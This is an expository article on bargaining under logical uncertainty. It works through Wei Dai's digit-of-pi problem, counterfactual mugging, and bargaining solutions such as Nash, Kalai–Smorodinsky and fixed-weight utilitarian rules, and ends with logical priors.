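# Bargaining between AI agents that do not yet know the result of a computation

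## The digit-of-pi problem and the ideas it needs

Bargaining under logical uncertainty is a problem in decision theory and bargaining theory. Two agents with different goals know that a mathematical fact will decide which of them ends up with power, but neither has worked it out yet. Both may gain from making a deal before they know the answer. However, the fact is already fixed rather than a matter of chance, and anyone with enough computing power can find it. Most of the work on the problem dates from 2009 or later and consists of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong and some papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group.

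The central example comes from March 2012, when Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* asked readers to imagine waking up as a paperclip maximiser, an agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Omega, a stock figure in such thought experiments who is honest and extremely good at computing and predicting, says it has calculated the millionth digit of pi. The digit is odd, so Omega has given the paperclip maximiser control of the universe. If the digit had been even, Omega would have built a different universe and given control of it to a staples maximiser. The paperclip maximiser checks the calculation and gets the same answer.

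| Millionth digit of pi | Who holds control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staples maximiser | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

Whoever is in charge therefore rules a universe that is ten billion times better at making what the other one wants.

Suppose neither agent knows the digit yet, and each thinks odd and even equally likely. If both intend to keep any control they get, the paperclip maximiser has a 50% chance of 10^10 paperclips and otherwise gets none, an average of 5×10^9. If both intend to hand control over, it gets nothing when the digit is odd and 10^20 paperclips when the digit is even, an average of 5×10^19. The staples maximiser gets the same averages in staples. Each would do very slightly better still if it kept control while the other handed it over, since it would get 10^20 in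 one case and 10^10 in the other, and the other agent would get nothing. A commenter under the post noticed that this makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does.

Once the digit has come out odd, the staples maximiser demands that the paperclip maximiser give up the universe. It argues that the paperclip maximiser, before it knew the digit, would have wanted to commit to a deal in which each gives the other control. If the paperclip maximiser complies, it loses 10^10 paperclips and gets none in return. Nobody made this deal, and in Wei Dai's original version of the story nobody could have made it earlier, because the digit has already been computed when the paperclip maximiser wakes up.

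In the comments, Wei Dai supplied a version in which the agent can act before it knows the digit. Omega explains the arrangement without revealing the digit and offers the agent the chance to replace itself with another agent that will later surrender control. The agent cannot compute the digit now but will be able to later. At even odds the replacement looks like an excellent deal, so it is hard to maintain that the staples maximiser is simply wrong. The even odds depend partly on how Omega chose the digit, however. Another commenter pointed out that the answer may change if Omega searched the round-numbered places of pi for an odd digit, since an agent that knew this would have no reason to think an even digit equally likely.

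### The basic terms

An agent's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. For a paperclip maximiser, it can be the number of paperclips. Expected utility is the average of these numbers weighted by each outcome's probability, so a 50% chance of ten paperclips has an expected utility of five. Both plans leave the paperclip maximiser with a 50% chance of getting nothing, and the exchange gives it more paperclips in the other half of the cases. Any agent that prefers more paperclips to fewer would therefore choose the exchange, even if it doesn't value every paperclip equally.

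Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, define logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, even though the definition of pi determines the digit and mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in the long run. Ordinary probability theory rules this out because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. A reasoner who met that standard would already know the millionth digit and would have nothing to bargain about. A logical coin is a computable fact used in place of a coin toss, such as the parity of the millionth digit here.

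Ex ante means before the parties know the deciding fact, and ex post means after. A lottery ticket has some value ex ante and, if it loses, none ex post. With a physical coin, the terms also mark a change in the world, because there was no result before the toss. The result of a logical coin, such as a digit of pi, was always fixed, so the terms refer only to what somebody knows. This is one reason the staples maximiser's appeal to an earlier standpoint is harder to assess than it would be after a real toss.

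An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other. If two people divide a cake and throw a slice away, the result is not Pareto optimal, because one of them could have eaten the slice. In the digit-of-pi problem, whether a plan is Pareto optimal depends on whether the digit is known. Ex ante, before the agents know the digit, the plan on which both keep control is not Pareto optimal, because the exchange is far better for both. Ex post, once they know the digit is odd, keeping control is Pareto optimal, because every alternative leaves the paperclip maximiser with fewer paperclips. Given what it now knows, the paperclip maximiser can refuse the demand without wasting anything, but refusing carries out half of a plan that both agents would have rejected ex ante.

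The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. For a buyer and a seller, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the goods. In Wei Dai's problem, the ex ante disagreement point is an expected 5×10^9 paperclips for one agent and an expected 5×10^9 staples for the other. Ex post, if the digit is odd, it is 10^10 paperclips for the paperclip maximiser and no staples for the staples maximiser, which then has nothing left to offer.

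A policy is a plan for every case that might arise, or, in the terms of Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a map from observations to actions. "Take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and so is "hand over control if I turn out to hold it". An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which case it is in, even when the action that policy prescribes now looks bad. Soares and Fallenstein present the idea as following Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies. Wei Dai introduced what is now called updateless decision theory in a post on the forum in August 2009, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

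Demski and Garrabrant use a small card game to show what such an agent does. Alice draws a card at random, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses are set so that he does best by stating his honest probability. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob's probability drops to zero and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so if she shows her low cards, he will recognise a hidden card as a high one and she will lose a whole dollar. Her expected loss under that policy is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents each time. An updateless Alice therefore hides a low card and loses 25 cents, even though she would have lost nothing by showing it.

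### Counterfactual mugging, with a coin and with a digit

As Demski and Garrabrant remark, Alice's game is equivalent to an older, simpler puzzle from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which can predict what a person would do, says it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega now asks the person for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the person $10,000, but only if they would have handed over the $100 after tails. Paying changes nothing else, and the offer will never be repeated.

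After the toss, payment looks absurd, since the $10,000 is gone for good. Before the toss it looked attractive. A person disposed to refuse has an expected gain of zero, because Omega neither takes money after tails nor gives any after heads. A person disposed to pay has an expected gain of

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.

Someone who knew of the game in advance could secure this sum by ordinary means. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the player would forfeit $1,000 for refusing to give Omega the $100. But in his story the player hears of the game only after the coin has landed, too late to sign such a contract. The question is whether the player should pay anyway, because paying is part of the better policy.

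In September 2009 Nesov published a sequel, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, that replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says the digit is 8, which is even, and therefore asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to a person who would have given up the $100 in the even case.

As in the coin-toss version, a player who has not computed the digit gives odd and even the same probability, and the expected gain from being a payer is $4,950. Nesov also suggested treating the digit's position as what varies. If Omega had picked the place in pi at random, the draw would be a chance event like a coin toss, and an odd digit would have been a real possibility. He said he was arguing against the intuition, which he considered false, that a coin could land either way but a logical truth could not.

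The intuition is still hard to dismiss. We can describe a world in which the coin lands heads because the thumb pushes a little harder, with everything else unchanged, but any description of a world in which the 10,000th digit of pi is odd contains a contradiction. It is unclear what Omega would be predicting when it predicts how a player would act in such a world. In the comments under Nesov's sequel, Wei Dai pressed this point by asking whether one should still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, or with zero. If not, the digit of pi must differ from these numbers in some way other than being unknown, because in Nesov's story the player can apparently work out the digit.

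The contrast between the coin and the digit of pi is somewhat weaker than it first appears. In a postscript to the original puzzle, Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the branches of reality that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics allows. He did this so that players could not console themselves with the thought that another copy of them collects the $10,000. Heads was therefore never going to happen with this coin either. Anyone who would pay after such a toss already gives weight to a case that the facts rule out. To refuse to pay in the digit-of-pi version, they would have to argue that giving weight to a contradictory case is worse than giving weight to one that merely does not occur. They could argue this, but not on the grounds that the coin could have landed otherwise.

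Wei Dai's problem has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. If the digit is odd, the paperclip maximiser is in the position of the player after tails, and must give up 10^10 paperclips for the sake of the 10^20 it would have received if the digit had been even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, posted a week after Wei Dai's post, describes his problem as apparently equivalent to a variant of counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. In that variant, the player can compute the result once the offer arrives, but must settle on a way of deciding beforehand, while still ignorant of the result. Omega has no interests in the mugging and its terms are fixed, but the staples maximiser has a goal of its own. The paperclip maximiser therefore has to consider whether the staples maximiser would have kept its side of the bargain, and why the bargain should take this form rather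 than another.

### What Wei Dai left open

Wei Dai did not say whether the staples maximiser is right. He observed that if it is, agents should in general act as if they had committed to the deals they would have made had they not known certain logical facts that they do know. If it is wrong, this raises the question of whether the two agents should also have declined to exchange control before either knew the digit. Declining would mean choosing 5×10^9 paperclips over an expected 5×10^19. But if they should have agreed, one of them will have no reason to carry out the deal when the time comes, unless something binds it to do so.

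A principle that requires agents to set knowledge aside must also specify how much to set aside. Wei Dai asked what deal the paperclip maximiser would have made if it had not known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1+1=2. One can imagine not having computed a distant digit, but it is much less clear what somebody ignorant of elementary addition would agree to, or how they would work out that 5×10^19 is more than 5×10^9. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a later post on the same difficulty, describes the desired agent as ignorant enough to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, but not so ignorant that it loses sight of the problem's structure and acts at random. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed combining updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty among the field's open problems.

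Wei Dai's last question concerns two people who are jointly building an AI and have to agree on its goals. They do not know how capable it will become or how efficiently it will be able to serve each of them, and he counts these as logical facts. They could give the AI a weighted average of their two utility functions now, with fixed weights that determine how much each person's utility counts. The weights will probably look wrong once the AI knows what it can achieve for each of them. Or they could program in both utility functions separately and let the AI set the weights later using a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one of the available outcomes given what each side would get without a deal. Wei Dai also applied the staples maximiser's reasoning to this negotiation, suggesting that the two builders could bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

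## What is gained by bargaining before a coin is flipped

Replacing the digit of pi with an ordinary coin lets us study the economics without the puzzle about mathematical facts. Suppose a coin decides which of two parties, A and B, gets control. Whoever has control can keep 1 unit of what it wants, give the other party 10 units of what that party wants, or choose any mixture, such as keeping 0.3 and giving 7. Both parties agree that the coin is fair, and each cares only about its own units. This example has the same structure as Wei Dai's problem, with smaller numbers.

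### Two rules for dividing the gains

Bargaining theory starts from the pairs of utilities that the parties can reach together and from the disagreement point. Write u_A and u_B for what A and B get from a deal, and d_A and d_B for what they get without one. John Nash's solution, from 1950, considers the pairs that give each party at least its disagreement utility and picks the one with the largest product

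(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

Nash derived this formula from a short list of axioms. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* lists four that are standard in the field. Two of them require the solution to stay the same when the zero point or the units of a party's utility scale change, so nobody has to decide how many paperclips are worth one staple. The other two require the solution to be Pareto optimal and to give equal gains to parties in identical positions. Nash's result also needs independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice.

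The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, looks at how much each party could hope for. Let m_A be the most A can get while B still gets at least d_B, and define m_B in the same way. The solution is the Pareto optimal pair at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(u_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B).

The two rules often agree, but not always. Suppose A and B divide one unit, get nothing if they fail to agree, and B has no use for more than half. Nash's solution gives each of them one half, just as it would if B could use the whole unit. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A two thirds and B one third, because the most A could gain is twice the most B could gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the second solution comes from replacing Nash's independence axiom with one called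 monotonicity. Roughly, if new options raise the most one party could get at every level of the other's utility, that party should not end up with less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider Nash's axiom open to dispute, since a party's highest attainable utility might reasonably affect what it aspires to.

### Working the one-and-ten example

Suppose the coin has landed and A has control, but A cannot use it without B's agreement, so that both get nothing if they disagree. If A keeps a share t, it gets t units and B gets 10(1 − t). The Nash product is 10t(1 − t), which is largest when t is one half. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the same answer, since A could hope for 1 and B for 10, and half of each is available. A therefore gets 0.5 and B gets 5. If B wins control, the numbers are reversed. Before the flip, each party expects

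½ × 0.5 + ½ × 5 = 2.75.

Now suppose the winner can keep everything without asking anyone. The disagreement point after A wins is 1 for A and 0 for B. If A used its control to give B something, A would have less than 1, and B has nothing to offer in return. So A keeps its unit under either rule, and before the flip each party expects only 0.5.

If the parties talk before the flip, they can agree that the winner will use control entirely for the loser's benefit. Each then has a 50% chance of receiving 10 units, which is an expected value of 5 units.

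| Arrangement | Winner gets | Loser gets | Each expects before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps everything | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either rule after the flip, if both get nothing without a deal | 0.5 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Control passes to the loser | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Both rules pick the last arrangement if the parties apply them before the flip. The most A could expect is 5.5, from keeping everything when it wins and receiving everything when it loses, which would leave B with nothing. The efficient deals range from that one, through 5 for each, to 5.5 for B and nothing for A. The Nash product is largest when each expects 5, whether the parties would otherwise get nothing or 0.5 each. Each party loses 2.25 or 4.5 units if they apply the rule after the flip, and choosing between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky would not help them.

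The extra units come from an exchange of promises. Starting from the split that gives the winner 0.5, A could promise to give up that last half unit if it wins, so that B gets 5 more, and B could promise the same in return. Each would have an even chance of losing 0.5 or gaining 5. After the flip, only the winner can still give up its half unit, and the loser can give nothing in return.

### Why the weight has to stay the same

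A more general result explains the example. Suppose there are several cases, the parties agree on the probability of each, and what they do in one case does not limit what they can do in another. They can also split things or hold lotteries between any two options. Then every policy that is Pareto optimal ex ante maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' utilities, with the same weights in every case.

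1. A policy picks a pair of utilities (a_j, b_j) for each case j, which has probability p_j. Before anyone knows which case has come up, A expects a = Σ p_j a_j and B expects b = Σ p_j b_j.
2. Let S be the set of all pairs (a, b) that the parties can expect under some policy. Because they can hold lotteries, S is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
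3. Take a Pareto optimal policy with expectations (a, b). No point in S is better for both parties, so S does not overlap the region of points that would be. That region is convex too, and a straight line through (a, b) can always separate two such sets. The slope of the line gives weights w_A and w_B, neither of them negative and at least one positive. No point in S has a larger weighted sum than w_A a + w_B b.
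4. Suppose the policy did not maximise this weighted sum in some case k. The parties could switch to a better pair in that case and leave the others alone, which would raise the overall sum by p_k times the improvement. Step 3 says no policy has a higher sum, so this is impossible.

Conversely, if both weights are positive and a policy maximises the weighted sum in every case, it also maximises the weighted sum of expectations. No change can help one party without hurting the other, because such a change would increase that sum.

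Both parties lose out if they wait until after the flip to apply Nash's rule. If A has won, every split satisfies u_A + u_B/10 = 1, and the even split maximises a weighted sum only if a unit for B counts one tenth as much as a unit for A. If B has won, a unit for B has to count ten times as much as a unit for A. Because the relative weight changes by a factor of a hundred depending on how the coin lands, the parties could both gain by trading across the two cases. The weight changes because, in Nash's formula, a party's weight at the solution is proportional to one divided by its gain. The party with the smaller absolute gain therefore counts for more, and after the flip this is always the winner.

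In this example, it hardly matters which fixed weight the parties choose. Handing over control is best in both cases as long as a unit for B counts for more than a tenth of a unit for A and less than ten units. In the digit-of-pi problem, the corresponding range is from 10^-10 to 10^10 paperclips per staple. The choice matters more when the parties' opportunities are less lopsided or when one of them is more likely to win.

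A fixed weight can leave a party below its disagreement point once the coin has landed. If the winner can keep everything, its disagreement utility after the flip is 1, and the best deal gives it 0. A rule that guaranteed each party its disagreement utility after the flip would rule out every deal in this version of the example. Before the flip, neither party loses by giving up that guarantee, since the deal raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 5. After the flip, the winner has a reason to reopen the bargain, but the theorem assumes that it cannot.

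The deal wastes nothing after the flip. With positive weights, an ex ante Pareto optimal policy is also Pareto optimal in each case, although many policies that are optimal in each case are not optimal ex ante. This depends on the parties having the same information and being able to choose any policy together. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*, a forum post about conflict between advanced AI systems, warns that when agents are uncertain about each other, their best available strategies can lead to outcomes that are wasteful ex post. A and B have no private information, which is one source of that uncertainty.

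### Armstrong's aircraft carrier

Stuart Armstrong introduced the fixed-weight result to LessWrong in a 2010 post, *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell*. In his example, two players can take €1 and €3, €2 each, or €3 and €1, or they can give the first player an aircraft carrier and the second nothing. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery that gives the first player a 50% chance of the carrier and the second player a 50% chance of €3. Armstrong thought Nash's solution did better, but if the carrier is worth thousands of euros and utility is proportional to money, Nash's solution also gives the first player almost exactly a 50% chance of the carrier.

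He then supposed that the players must choose a rule before they know which of them will be offered the carrier. If they plan to use Kalai–Smorodinsky, each has a 25% chance of getting the carrier, plus an expected 75 cents or so. If they agree that whoever gets the offer will take the carrier, each has a 50% chance. Nobody ends up below the disagreement point here, because the player without the carrier would also have got nothing if the talks had failed. In the one-and-ten example, the winner has to give up more, because they could have kept a unit.

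Armstrong proved the result in both directions, writing the weighted sum as U1 + μU2, and extended it to players who face several independent games in a row. Two games with €10 at stake are independent if the players value each euro equally. Games for a left shoe and then the right shoe are not, because a player who has won the first shoe cares more about the second. Armstrong concluded that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are acceptable for a single game known in advance but inferior when the players do not know which game is coming.

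A commenter called Perplexed objected that the example showed no fault in either solution. Perplexed argued that Pareto optimality depends on what the bargainers know, as it does in the digit-of-pi problem. A split of the chance of the carrier is efficient only for players who know who has the offer. Perplexed also pointed out that any efficient bargain in a single game is equivalent to some choice of μ. Armstrong's real addition was the advice to choose μ before the flip and keep to it afterwards.

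The correction is right about the two solutions, and Armstrong accepted its substance in his reply. He called them Pareto optimal in a single game but not when players use them to settle the parts of a larger one. He added that the constant weight followed from requiring only that the result be efficient in expectation, without assuming that the players should be consistent over time. Another commenter suggested letting the players renegotiate between deals how much each of them counts, while keeping the exchange rate between their utilities constant. Armstrong answered that they would lose utility with every change in μ.

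### One decision or all of them

The same loss can occur when nothing is uncertain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat a person's doubt about morality as a negotiation between the moral theories the person finds credible. Their character Jenny, who gives equal credence to two theories, must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. Under one theory, a form of utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better, but it matters much more that the money goes to reducing extinction risk. Under the other, which is closer to common sense, giving to the homeless is slightly better, but it matters much more that Jenny does not kill.

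| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Money to extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Money to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The first number in each pair is the combination's value according to utilitarianism, and the second is its value according to common sense. If Jenny applies Nash's solution to each decision separately, she should toss a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 according to both theories. If she treats the two decisions as one, she can follow each theory on the decision where it assigns higher stakes. With the disagreement point that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, Nash's solution is then to let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which has a value of 9 according to both theories.

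Jenny makes both decisions, whereas A and B face only one of their two cases, but the arithmetic is similar. In each problem the parties lose because a rule applied to one part at a time cannot take account of how much is at stake in the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against Nash's solution. Nobody can bargain over every decision in a lifetime at once, so a usable theory should give roughly the same answers whether small decisions are taken separately or in large combinations. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected moral value, which adds the theories' values after putting them on a common scale, works better overall. Adding values treats separate decisions consistently, but somebody has to choose the scale, which again means choosing a weight.

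Money lets bargainers link decisions they would otherwise make separately. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob are dividing tokens. If they can bargain only over the tokens, both solutions split the tokens between them. If they can also pay each other, a deal in which Bob takes every token and Alice gets a fair share of the money can be better for both. The early deal between A and B works like such a payment, except that instead of money, each offers a promise about what it will do if it wins.

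### Not knowing who will win and not knowing who one is

Perplexed compared Armstrong's advice with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. John Harsanyi had used a similar idea in 1953. He imagined someone judging between social arrangements as if they had an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's tastes and circumstances. If this person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, they will favour the arrangement with the highest average utility. With two people, this means maximising the sum of their utilities with equal weights.

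Those equal weights have a definite meaning only once the two agents' utilities can be compared. To take the average, the imagined judge has to compare being a paperclip maximiser with five paperclips to being a staples maximiser with five staples. The axioms do not fix an exchange rate between the two, so the judge has to choose one, and that choice in effect sets the weights.

In 1955 Harsanyi derived a weighted sum without asking anyone to imagine not knowing who they will be. He assumed that the preferences of each person and of society over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, the weights can all be positive, but the axioms do not determine their sizes. The fixed-weight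 theorem gives much the same formula but assumes less, because it requires only an efficient policy and does not assume that A and B together have preferences of their own.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) review both of Harsanyi's results and stress that neither extends well to Leonard Savage's framework, in which people form their own probabilities for events. This is a serious limitation because most economists treat that framework as the standard one. A and B avoid it by agreeing that the coin is fair, but parties who disagree about the odds need a different theorem. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption about society's preferences. If one indivisible good can go to either of two people with equal claims, an equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same whether society gives the good to one of them outright or tosses a coin, and Diamond thought the coin toss was better. His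 objection has less force against a bargain between A and B, because each wants a chance of the good for itself and neither would sign a deal that gave everything to the other for certain.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that people behind the veil should not assign themselves an equal chance of each position, because they have no good basis for any probabilities. He thought they should choose the principles under which the worst-off position is as good as possible. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but we can apply his rule to the results of the one-and-ten example. The winner would keep 10/11 of a unit and give the loser 10/11 of a unit, so that neither ended up with less than about 0.91. This protects the winner from getting nothing, but it lowers each party's expected amount to 0.91 units, compared with 5 under the exchange of control. Rawls's rule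 also requires identifying who is worst off, but it doesn't settle how to compare the positions of people who want different things.

Unlike someone behind a veil of this kind, A and B each know who they are and what they want, and are uncertain only about who will win. A accepts the exchange because it expects more paperclips from it, and it does not have to be impartial or care about B.

The difference affects the result when the coin is biased. Suppose A wins control 95% of the time. If both keep whatever control they win, A expects 0.95 and B expects 0.05. Under the full exchange, A expects 0.5 and B expects 9.5, so A refuses. Someone who did not know whether they would be A or B, and who valued a unit for either equally, would still choose the full exchange because it has the highest average. A and B can instead agree that B hands over control whenever it wins, while A keeps part of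 what it wins. If they use Nash's solution before the flip, A keeps about 73%, which gives A about 1.2 expected units and B about 2.5. This deal reflects the bargaining power A gets from its better odds, which a person behind Harsanyi's veil would ignore.

### Rules that reward an early agreement

Agreeing early is easier if neither party can gain by stalling, but Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule do not ensure this. Suppose a fair coin will be flipped. After heads, A and B can divide one unit however they like. After tails, they can instead carry out a joint project that gives A 3 units and B 1. Without a deal, both get nothing. If they wait for the flip, either rule splits the unit evenly after heads, so A expects 1.75 and B expects 0.75. If they apply Nash's rule before the flip, B gets the whole unit after heads to offset A's larger share of the project, so A expects only 1.5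 and B expects 1. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A expects about 1.67, which is still less than it would get by waiting. A therefore has a reason to delay agreement until after the flip.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, worked out which rules avoid this. He first considered a linearity condition, which in effect means that the parties get the same expected utilities whether they apply the rule before or after the uncertainty is resolved. A Pareto optimal rule that satisfies this condition must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. He then weakened the condition to concavity, under which deciding early may help the parties but never harms any of them. A concave rule that is Pareto optimal and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.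 An egalitarian rule gives the parties equal gains on some chosen scale and makes those gains as large as possible.

The one-and-ten example shows the difference between the two conditions. Under a utilitarian rule with equal weights, the winner hands over control whether the parties apply the rule before or after the flip, so each expects 5. An egalitarian rule also gives each party 5 if they apply it to their expectations before the flip, but only 10/11 if they apply it afterwards. Under the egalitarian rule, the parties have no reason to delay, and they lose most of the gain if they do.

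Myerson's axioms do not determine the weights of the utilitarian rule or the scale of the egalitarian one. They also allow ties. If a unit for B counts exactly one tenth as much as a unit for A, every split after A wins has the same weighted sum, so the rule needs another way to choose among them. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that, for two people, the rules that satisfy linearity and a weak form of Pareto optimality are exactly the utilitarian rules that break ties in an egalitarian way.

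Perles and Maschler approached delay through bargaining theory in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, published the same year as Myerson's work. They observed that people often bargain over expected utilities, so the set of available utilities changes as uncertain events are settled. They wanted a solution under which the parties would always prefer to agree at once. *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games* lists their axioms, which require the solution to be Pareto optimal, treat symmetric parties alike, not depend on the units of utility, change continuously with that set, and be super-additive. Super-additivity means that if the parties add two bargaining problems together and solve the combined problem, each gets at least as much as it would in total from solving them separately.

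These axioms settle the example of the unit and the joint project. The parties split the unit evenly by symmetry, and they take 3 and 1 from the project by Pareto optimality. If they agree before the flip, super-additivity guarantees A an expected payoff of at least 1.75 and B at least 0.75. Those amounts leave nothing more to share, so the solution has to give them exactly that, and A no longer gains by stalling.

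The Perles–Maschler solution does not help parties who wait until after the flip to bargain. In the one-and-ten example, it then divides the gains as Nash's rule does, and each party's expectation is still 2.75. It also works only for two parties. Perles showed in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) that no solution satisfies all the axioms for three. The axioms pick a definite outcome for each two-person problem, and so indirectly a weight, but the weight can differ from one problem to the next. Parties who want the benefits of a fixed weight therefore have to apply the solution once, to all the cases together.

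### Choosing the weight

Armstrong ended his post by admitting that the fixed-weight theorem does not determine what μ should be. Each player wants the other to count for less, so they have to bargain over μ. They do this only once, so they cannot improve the result by averaging over later bargains. They could use Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, or the value they both place on a common currency. If they chose μ by maximising another weighted sum, they would have to bargain over the weight in that sum instead.

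One common proposal is the relative utilitarian solution. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato 2007) defines it as rescaling each party's utility to run from zero to one and then maximising the sum. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023) argues for it from individual rationality. If a bargaining solution is to pick what a single agent with expected-utility preferences would most prefer, the parties should never be strictly better or worse off for randomising between the actions it recommends. Peitler finds that neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's can be understood as such an agent's choice, whereas these two requirements and some standard axioms lead to the relative utilitarian solution.

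*Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) recommends the same solution because, unlike the other two, it is efficient ex ante when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems. In the one-and-ten example, this is true only if the parties rescale their utilities before the flip. Each party's expected utility then runs from 0 to 5.5, the weights are equal, and the solution is the full exchange. If they rescale after A has won, A's utility runs from 0 to 1 and B's from 0 to 10, so B's utility gets a tenth of the weight of A's. The rescaled utilities then sum to one for every split, including the one in which A keeps everything, so the solution no longer requires them to exchange control.

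Rescaling also favours whoever has least to gain. In a later post, *Gains from trade*, Armstrong scaled each party's utility so that zero was what it gets by default and one was the best it could get. He applied this to a trade between a galactic republic and a slug-like creature that owns a leaf and would like a galaxy's worth of them. The republic can gain only a tiny amount from the slug, so rescaling multiplies its utility by a huge factor, while the slug's enormous possible gain shrinks to one. The sum then reflects the republic's wishes almost entirely. Armstrong considered this appropriate, since the republic has nearly all the power. Someone who wanted the weight to express fairness would have to object, and the fixed-weight theorem doesn't settle which of them is right.

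A commenter on Armstrong's first post noticed that the weight also depends on how likely the parties think each case is. When A and B are equally likely to win, Nash's solution before the flip is compatible with any weight for B's units between one tenth and ten times that of A's. When A wins 95% of the time, it requires a weight of exactly one tenth. The parties therefore have to agree on the probabilities before they can agree on the weight.

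## How to model an agent that has not finished a computation

A and B can inspect a physical coin and agree that it is fair. With a digit of pi, they need some other reason to treat odd and even as equally likely. Under standard probability theory, anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic cannot assign the two outcomes equal probability.

### The conflict with probability theory

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows why the laws of probability conflict with uncertainty about an unfinished computation. If A implies B, these laws require B to be at least as probable as A. Let B be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, it is provable, and any sentence implies a provable one, so "1+1=2" implies B. A reasoner who follows the laws must then be as sure of B as of 1+1=2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and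 B must get probability zero. The reasoner therefore can't give B a probability of one half, even before computing the digit.

The usual defence of the law is that people who break it will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses them money however things turn out. This defence is weaker for mathematical facts. Suppose someone sells 50-cent tickets that pay $1 if the millionth digit is odd, and others at the same price that pay $1 if it is even. The digit is odd, so a customer who buys only odd tickets gains 50 cents on each one. But a customer has to compute the digit to know which tickets to buy, so the seller is in danger only from people who can calculate more than the seller.

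An old remedy, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to I. J. Good in 1950 and Ian Hacking in 1967, is to apply the law only after the reasoner has proved that one statement implies the other. Before that, the reasoner may give the digit even odds, but may also give it odds of 95 to 5 for no reason. This is too permissive for a bargainer, because the odds affect which deals it accepts. In the one-and-ten example, agent A agrees to a full exchange of control at even odds but refuses it if it gives itself a 95% chance of winning.

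### Weights over theories that may be contradictory

One way to get definite odds is to fix them in advance with a logical prior, which assigns weights to mathematical possibilities, including some that are in fact impossible. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes three attempts to build one. They grew out of a September 2013 workshop and the logical-coin version of counterfactual mugging, which replaces the coin toss with a computable digit. An agent too weak to compute the digit wants any stronger successor it writes to pay Omega, but a successor that used its own knowledge of the digit would refuse. The participants wanted the successor to act on its creator's ignorance when deciding whether to pay, but still calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet.

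The participants began with a method that Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano had developed for consistent theories. It starts with no axioms and considers every possible axiom in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes the axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise, the method adds either the axiom or its negation at random. This method can't model someone who doesn't know the digit, because once the theory includes the axioms of arithmetic, it settles every digit of pi. The participants therefore tried to replace consistency with local consistency, which requires only that a theory has no short proof of a contradiction.

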